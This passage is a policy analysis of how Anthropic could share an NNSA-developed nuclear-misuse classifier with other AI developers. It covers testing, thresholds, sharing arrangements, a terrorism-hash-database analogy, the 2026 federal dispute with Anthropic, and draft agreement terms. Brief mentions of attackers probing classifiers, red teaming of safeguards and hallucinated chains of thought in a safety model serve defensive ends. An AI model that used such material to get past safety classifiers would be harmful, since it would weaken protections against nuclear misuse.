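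Accuracy is a larger concern. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reported that the bigger of the two models was right 46.3% of the time on an internal OpenAI test with several policies, ahead of GPT-5 at 43.2%. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. The test did not cover NNSA's indicators, so accuracy on a single nuclear policy could be quite different.

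The classifier's visible reasoning could help a reviewer see which indicator led to a flag. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* has a section on hallucinated chains of thought, so a reviewer should check the reasoning against the conversation. The reasoning would probably also mention the confidential indicators, in which case the company would have to protect its logs as carefully as the indicator list.

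TechInformed noted that computing cost and delay can make it impractical to run these models on everything. A company could first run a lightweight filter that only checks whether a conversation concerns nuclear subjects. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI uses a topic filter like this for biology. Only the second stage would need NNSA's list, so the filter would require no secret information.

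### Rebuilding it or taking the finished weights

A company that received the finished weights could start testing within days and would have the version whose labels NNSA had checked. There is some evidence that such a classifier can work with different chatbots. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers that guarded two different Claude models, and thought the difference between the models hardly affected the comparison because robustness depends mainly on the classifier. But both models came from Anthropic, and another company's chatbot may differ from Claude more than Claude models differ from one another.

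If the nuclear classifier resembles Anthropic's newer system, other companies could not use its first stage, a linear probe. The probe reads the activations of one particular model, and the same values represent something different in another, so Google or OpenAI would have to train a new probe on its own model. The second stage reads ordinary text and could in principle run anywhere, but sharing it would require Anthropic to give a rival a modified copy of one of its commercial models.

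Finished weights are also harder to adapt. If a recipient saw too many false alarms about submarine reactors, it could raise the threshold score for every conversation, but correcting that one subject would require suitable examples and more training.

Rebuilding from the list avoids these difficulties. The recipient can generate examples in its users' languages, imitate the style of its own chatbot's answers, and train a probe on its own activations. It can also fix a mistake without asking a competitor. But Anthropic's 94.8% figure would not apply to the new classifier, which might be better or worse. NNSA would also have to check another set of results.

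Anthropic might be able to share only its classifier's scores, rather than the indicator list or the classifier's weights. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores from a larger classifier and found that this worked about as well as using labels from their system for generating synthetic examples. A second company could similarly write its own synthetic nuclear conversations, have Anthropic score them, and train a classifier on the scores. It would never see the list or the weights, and no user's conversation would leave either company. However, the new classifier would copy many of Anthropic's mistakes, and a large enough set of scored examples might reveal some of the list's contents.

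A company with strong engineers would probably end up with a better classifier by rebuilding the shared one, because it could keep adapting its version to its own traffic. A small company without the staff to train and maintain a classifier might do better with finished weights or a model that applies the list directly. Either company would need to run a similar trial before relying on whichever it chose.

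### How a receiving company could test it

#### Running it without consequences

The company should start with a shadow deployment, in which the classifier labels conversations but the labels have no effect on users. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This lets the company measure the flag rate before anyone loses access by mistake. Meanwhile, the company should keep its existing safeguards running and have staff review the most alarming flags immediately in case one is real.

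A trial run in a quiet month could understate how many conversations the classifier will flag. The Middle East episode suggests that flags rise when nuclear weapons are in the news, so the company should either extend the trial until it includes such a period or, if its privacy rules allow, replay conversations from an earlier one.

The trial should also confirm that the classifier covers all the intended traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's coverage. A company could check for such gaps by sending a few known test prompts through each route to its model, including its app, business customers' software, cloud partners and contractors' accounts.

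#### Setting a threshold

Anthropic's threshold may produce a different flag rate on another company's traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, but the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. On another company's traffic, the rates could rise instead.

The company could set the classifier's threshold based on how many flags its staff can review. If it has a million nuclear conversations a month and can review 500 flags, about 95 of which might be real, it can tolerate a false positive rate of around 0.04%. It should then rerun the test prompts at the threshold that gives this rate, because fewer false alarms usually mean more misses. Anthropic said its deployed classifiers might be less robust than the ones in its public jailbreak challenge, partly because it wanted the deployed ones to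 have a lower false positive rate.

A company can set different thresholds for different purposes. A fairly low score could be enough to flag a conversation for later review, while only a very high one would block the answer. Monitoring after the conversation can also use larger, slower and more accurate models, because nobody is waiting for a reply.

#### Reviewing the flags

Reviewers would sort the flagged conversations into concerning, benign and unclear, and record what seems to have caused each false alarm. Engineers could then look for patterns to fix, such as repeated flags on one textbook exercise. Two people should independently judge the same sample of conversations, because frequent disagreement would mean that the precision figure depends on the reviewer.

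Most AI companies have few people who could tell an unusual reactor question from a sign of weapons work, and privacy rules may prevent them from sending a user's conversation to NNSA. They could instead write a synthetic version that keeps the technical question but removes everything about the user, much as Anthropic did for its original test, and ask NNSA about that version. If the technical question might be sensitive, they would have to send it through a secure channel.

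#### Trying other languages

Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said which languages the test covered. According to the Claude Opus 5 system card, the quality of the model's output varies by language, and a classifier fine-tuned from a similar model could vary too. The company receiving the classifier should measure detection and false positive rates separately in each of its main languages. About 300 benign conversations without a false positive would show, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate in one language is below 1%.

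Translating the existing prompts would be quick, but translations tend to keep the phrasing of English speakers. Native speakers with nuclear training could write more realistic prompts. These should include conversations that switch between languages, as many students and engineers do when they read English papers.

#### Testing with engineers and students

Nuclear specialists are the users most likely to trigger false alarms, but a random sample of traffic contains few of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with. The flag rate could therefore be low across all users but much higher among reactor engineers.

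The company could ask nuclear engineering departments, hospitals and power companies to use the chatbot for ordinary work during the trial. Forty students who each asked 75 questions would supply the 3,000 benign conversations needed to test for a rate of 0.1%. This would be somewhat weaker evidence than 3,000 independent conversations, because one student's questions tend to resemble one another. Arms-control researchers should be a separate group, since their legitimate work may be closer to the subject of the indicators than a reactor engineer's is.

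If the classifier still interferes with some professionals' work, the company could exempt them after checking who they are. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifier actions after examining their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules, and continues to monitor them. Such an exemption suits a power company better than a student, who may have no institution willing to vouch for a personal account.

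#### Getting an outside check

The company and Anthropic both have an interest in reporting a success, so someone else should run the final test. The tester could keep a set of prompts that neither company has seen, run them through the classifier, and return only the scores and a general description of the failures. Keeping the prompts secret would protect the indicators and stop the companies from training the classifier on the test.

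Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers before and after deployment. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifiers. Such testers could look for ways around a nuclear classifier, and NNSA could judge whether its labels were right.

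Given the weaknesses found after deployment, the company should rerun the private test after each major change and on a regular schedule, with some new prompts each time. A new chatbot may phrase its answers differently, an update to the classifier may fix one mistake and introduce another, and attackers will keep looking for wordings that get through.

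## Choosing what to share, with whom and on what terms

Anthropic, NNSA and the other developers can choose from at least five arrangements. Anthropic could publish only its method. NNSA could give its indicator list to each company, or let companies pass it to one another. One operator could run a classifier that all the developers query, or Anthropic could give the others its classifier's weights. All but the first depend on NNSA's consent and on what secrecy law allows.

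### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Protection gained | Exposure | Cost | User privacy | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the method only | None until NNSA agrees to work with another company | Very low | Low for Anthropic, high for anyone who follows the method | Conversations stay with each company | Companies that NNSA cannot or will not work with |
| NNSA gives each company the list | High if many take part, with partly different blind spots | One more copy per company | High for NNSA and for each company | Conversations stay with each company | Most foreign developers, and start-ups without the staff to build a classifier |
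| Companies pass the list to one another | Much the same, but sooner | One more copy per company, and NNSA may lose track of them | Low for NNSA; the recipient still has to build a classifier | Conversations stay with each company | Any company the holders decline to help |
| One hosted classifier | High while it works, with the same blind spots everywhere | One copy, which many users can probe | High for the operator, low for the others | Conversations go to an outsider | Companies that cannot send conversations out, and people running open-weight models privately |
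| Hand over the weights | High and quick, but hard to adapt | Highest, because nobody can recall or monitor a copy | Low for the recipient, plus a legal review | Conversations stay with each company | Companies that Anthropic or NNSA does not trust with a copy |

The main drawback of going through NNSA is the wait. The agency's work with Anthropic took about 16 months, including 12 months of red teaming at the start. If NNSA reused its list and needed only the last four months of work with each company, it could serve the other five members of the Frontier Model Forum one at a time in 20 months. If it repeated the whole process each time, the last company would wait more than six and a half years.

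Passing the list directly between companies would shorten that wait. NNSA could approve a named group once, keep a register of who holds a copy, and let the members exchange the list themselves. But a rival would then need Anthropic's cooperation as well as the agency's permission, and a company on bad terms with Anthropic would find that cooperation hard to get.

A hosted classifier is the worst option for users' privacy because their conversations must be sent to whoever runs it. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a month and 1% concern nuclear subjects, the company could use its own topic filter first and send out 1 million conversations instead of 100 million. Nearly all of those would still come from students, patients, engineers and people following the news. Encrypted matching would not solve this, because it cannot recognise the same idea in different words without a lot of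 computation.

The choice of operator also matters, because Anthropic would be reading its competitors' traffic if it ran the service, and NNSA, a weapons agency, would be reading private conversations. NNSA now has somewhere to host such a system. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the agency has authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, in collaboration with Amazon Web Services. There is no sign that NNSA plans to run a classifier there, and OpenAI or Google might hesitate to send conversations to a system that Amazon, another AI developer, helps to operate.

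For the largest developers, getting the list from NNSA looks like the best choice. They can afford to build their own classifiers, they don't have to send users' conversations to another company, and the legal position is clearer than if a competitor supplied the list. A small developer might do better with a hosted classifier, provided that it filters conversations by topic before sending them and the operator deletes what it receives. Sharing a classifier's weights is harder to justify, because a company that is allowed to hold the list can write it into a general classifier, and a company that isn't allowed to hold it probably shouldn't have the weights either.

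### How rivals share a terrorism database

Technology companies have shared a secret detection list before. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database for recognising terrorist images and videos. The following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which later became an independent non-profit and runs the database.

Members share hashes of files but not the files. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file to identify it. When one company finds an execution video, it can add the hash to the database with a label describing the content. The other members compare new uploads with the stored hashes. Some use perceptual hashing, which measures how an image looks and so can recognise a resized or slightly altered copy. Each company applies its own rules to matches, so removal is not automatic.

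The database is most useful when a video spreads quickly. In March 2019 a gunman streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and people uploaded edited copies across the internet. Facebook contributed hashes for more than 800 visually distinct versions, so other companies could recognise each one the first time a user posted it on their platforms.

Critics object that outsiders cannot inspect the entries. Legal scholar Evelyn Douek's *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) argued that arrangements like this one let companies make joint decisions about speech with little transparency or accountability. Human rights groups worry about footage from war zones, because an investigator may post a propaganda video as evidence of a crime. Users may never learn that their upload was removed because of another company's label.

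A case from 2022 shows that an error can persist even after many successful appeals. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found that a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of Meta's internal matching lists. Meta's software then removed the cartoon wherever it found a match. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon on the list until the Board took up the case. Only Meta used that list. In a shared database, a similar mistake could have spread to many sites, and a successful appeal on one would not necessarily have corrected the others.

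AI companies could let each member decide how to respond to a match, as GIFCT does, but they would need to check entries more strictly. A hash refers to one file, and a member that doubts the label can look at the file. A nuclear indicator is a general description, so a badly chosen one could flag thousands of different conversations. Anyone who reads the list also learns what the indicators are, whereas a hash reveals very little about the file it was made from.

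### Who would keep the list current

GIFCT's members can add a hash whenever they find new material, but AI companies cannot add indicators that rest on secret knowledge. NNSA would therefore have to remain the list's main author.

People's use of AI changes much faster than the physics of nuclear weapons. NNSA wrote its indicators for conversations in 2025, and they may not cover the warning signs that a model working alone for hours could leave in the files it opens and the programs it runs. News events also change what innocent people ask, as the false alarms over the Middle East showed.

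NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, told an audience in Washington that government could no longer accept procurement cycles of five to seven years because "we just wouldn't be able to keep up" with industry, FedScoop reported. He was talking about buying technology, but an indicator list that NNSA revised only every five to seven years would miss several generations of models.

NNSA could decide what goes on the list, and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which Anthropic credits with helping to develop the classifier, could do the routine testing. Companies could report false alarms and misses using synthetic examples, so that they wouldn't have to share users' words. The Frontier Model Forum could collect these reports and remove duplicates. It would be less suited to keeping the list, because it has no authority over government secrets and some of the companies that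 need the list are not members.

If NNSA has too few staff, the companies could pay for more, but the agency would then depend on money from businesses whose safeguards it was judging. Congress could avoid that conflict by funding the work, but the work could stop if a budget lapsed.

### What the 2026 dispute did to the partnership

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) traces the order to a dispute over a military contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials typically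 apply to foreign adversaries.

The order also affected the Department of Energy, which had helped build the classifier. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that an NNSA spokesperson said a week after the order that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

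Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the ban. She wrote that the measures appeared "designed to punish Anthropic", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wins US Court Order Pausing Trump Ban On AI Tool*. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, then restored the company's products to its catalogue (GSA, 2026). Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services regained access to Claude and their old conversations, TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'* reported.

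On 27 August a judge permanently barred the administration from enforcing rules meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. A month later Anthropic lost its challenge to the Pentagon's designation, according to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. The company had filed a separate case with an appeals court in Washington, which may explain why it won in August and lost in September.

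Neither Anthropic nor NNSA appears to have said publicly whether the nuclear work stopped in February or resumed after the March injunction. Other federal business has returned, but that doesn't show that the nuclear work did. Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban For Government Contractors*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the injunction did not require the government to use Anthropic's products, so NNSA was free to stay away. Anthropic lists the classifier among "past projects" with the Department of Energy in an announcement about the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for AI in science, but this may mean only that the first version was finished.

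Some security agencies worked with Anthropic despite the quarrel. In June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the company had teamed up with US intelligence agencies to test its Mythos model, which found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, reported that the White House chief of staff had personally approved the continued supply of Claude to the National Security Agency. NNSA may have made a similar exception, but no public source confirms this.

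The presidential order did not require Anthropic to switch off the classifier, which monitors the company's own traffic. A break with NNSA would have mattered more for work that needs the agency's staff, such as red teaming new models, checking labels and revising the indicators. The safeguard would have slowly become outdated without users noticing.

The consequences could have been much worse if other companies had relied on a classifier hosted by Anthropic. Hegseth declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Salem noted that Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million. Their lawyers would have had to decide within days whether using Anthropic's classifier broke the rule, and the cautious choice would have been to stop using it.

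In a second episode, in June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for all its customers. The government lifted the restrictions some weeks later, according to Newsday. The dispute concerned cybersecurity, but if Anthropic had built a shared nuclear classifier on one of those models, its rivals might have lost their screening overnight.

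Separate agreements between NNSA and each company would limit this kind of damage, because a dispute with one developer would leave the others' safeguards running. Companies using a hosted service could also keep their own simpler classifier as a fallback. Even with both measures, every company would still depend on one agency. A government lab in a nuclear-armed ally, such as Britain, could write and maintain an independent set of indicators, although the two governments would have to decide how much to tell each other.

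NNSA could also gain leverage over the companies. A developer that needed the agency's updates might hesitate to oppose the administration on surveillance or weapons, and other companies saw what happened to Anthropic when it did. An agreement should therefore allow NNSA to withhold updates only for nuclear security reasons.

### Voluntary adoption or a legal requirement

Recent AI laws treat help with nuclear weapons as a serious danger, but they let each company choose its own safeguards. None of the laws discussed below requires a developer to give a classifier or an indicator list to a rival.

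The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk that their most advanced models will enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The Code also recognises the advantages of working together, for example by sharing methods or infrastructure for model evaluations. That wording supports exchanging nuclear test prompts more directly than transferring the classifier. Meta, whose published framework omits nuclear weapons, declined to sign the Code.

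California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a nuclear weapon and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A blocked conversation would not usually count as one, so other companies would rarely learn through the law about a person whom one chatbot had stopped.

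California's SB 53 could indirectly encourage adoption because it requires developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If most large companies used an NNSA-tested classifier, a company without one would find that explanation harder to write. The *System card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU Code, so a practice that satisfied one might spread to the other.

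New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers nuclear weapons and relies on published safety plans and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, which is shorter than California's usual deadline, but the report still goes to the state, not to other developers.

The federal measures of 2026 are voluntary. An executive order that President Trump signed in June set up a framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to the Associated Press. NNSA could use that time to run its test prompts on a new model and the model's classifier. The government would learn which developers had weak nuclear safeguards, and NNSA could then offer those companies the list.

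In September, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a nonbinding White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. An outside auditor could check whether a company's nuclear safeguard works as the company claims, but the accord covers how each company governs itself and does not create a shared safeguard.

Congress could require nuclear screening. If it required every developer to use NNSA's list, the agency would have to give the list to every company the law covered, including those with poor security. Requiring developers to pass a private test would be safer. NNSA could keep the test prompts secret, set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false positive rate, and let companies meet them however they liked, so a company with a good classifier of its own would not have to replace it.

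One drawback of a test is that it would give NNSA power over which models could be sold. After the events of February, a developer might reasonably fear that officials would use that power to punish it over unrelated disputes, though an independent appeals process would reduce the risk. The cost of a mandatory test would also be hard to justify for small developers, because there is little public evidence so far that current models give people much help towards a nuclear weapon.

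Voluntary adoption is therefore a sensible start for companies that already want the safeguard, but the DNA suppliers' experience suggests that the others won't adopt it. Lawmakers could prepare for a later requirement by asking large developers to tell NNSA confidentially whether they screen for nuclear misuse and how they test the screening.

### What an agreement should contain

A working agreement would include NNSA as a party, because most transfers need its consent. The Forum's information-sharing agreement could supply some of the wording, but that agreement binds only the companies.

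Companies should be allowed to use the indicators only to build, test and repair safeguards against nuclear misuse, not to train general models, market products or monitor people for other purposes. The last restriction matters because a government or company could quietly add signs of political activism or leaks to the press to the list. Every new indicator should come with a written explanation of its relevance to nuclear risk that an auditor with the right clearance can read.

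Security terms should fit what each company holds. For the list, the terms could require a company to restrict access to named people, log every access and store the list on separate systems. Test prompts and the classifier's reasoning logs need similar protection. A company should report a suspected leak to NNSA within a day, since the agency may need to warn other holders. Security inspections should take place before the transfer, while NNSA can still refuse it.

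Each version of the list needs a number and a date after which companies must stop relying on it. NNSA could issue routine revisions every few months and urgent ones when somebody finds a serious gap. A recipient should test every revision on its own traffic before using it to block anyone, and should be free to postpone a change that produces many false alarms, as long as it tells NNSA why.

The agreement should require regular tests by an independent auditor. A short annual public report could give the number of conversations flagged, the number reviewers considered concerning, and the number of decisions companies reversed. Small counts might reveal an investigation, so the auditor could combine several companies' figures or delay publishing them. The auditor should also look for differences between languages and nationalities.

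Appeals are difficult because explaining a decision can reveal the indicator behind it. A company can still tell a user that a nuclear safeguard blocked an answer or closed an account, without naming the indicator. Someone not involved in the original decision should review the appeal within a fixed time. If the user wins, the company should restore the account, correct any warning it sent to other companies and report the error to whoever maintains the list. Meta's mistake with the Colombian cartoon lasted because the company didn't report the error in this way.

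Engineers and arms-control researchers who repeatedly trigger the classifier need an exemption so that they do not have to appeal each time. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists and was preparing one for cybersecurity in September 2026, according to the same *System card*. For a nuclear version, the agreement should let companies accept one another's checks if the user consents, so that a researcher does not have to be verified separately by six companies.

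Any party should be able to withdraw, but not so abruptly that users lose their protection. A company that leaves would return or destroy its copies of the list. Its classifier is harder to deal with because it may still contain traces of the indicators it was trained on. The agreement could let the company run its last approved version for a year while it builds a replacement, unless there has been a serious security breach. If NNSA withdrew, the companies should get the same year. Selling the company or moving the classifier abroad should trigger a new review, since NNSA would have approved the original owner and location.
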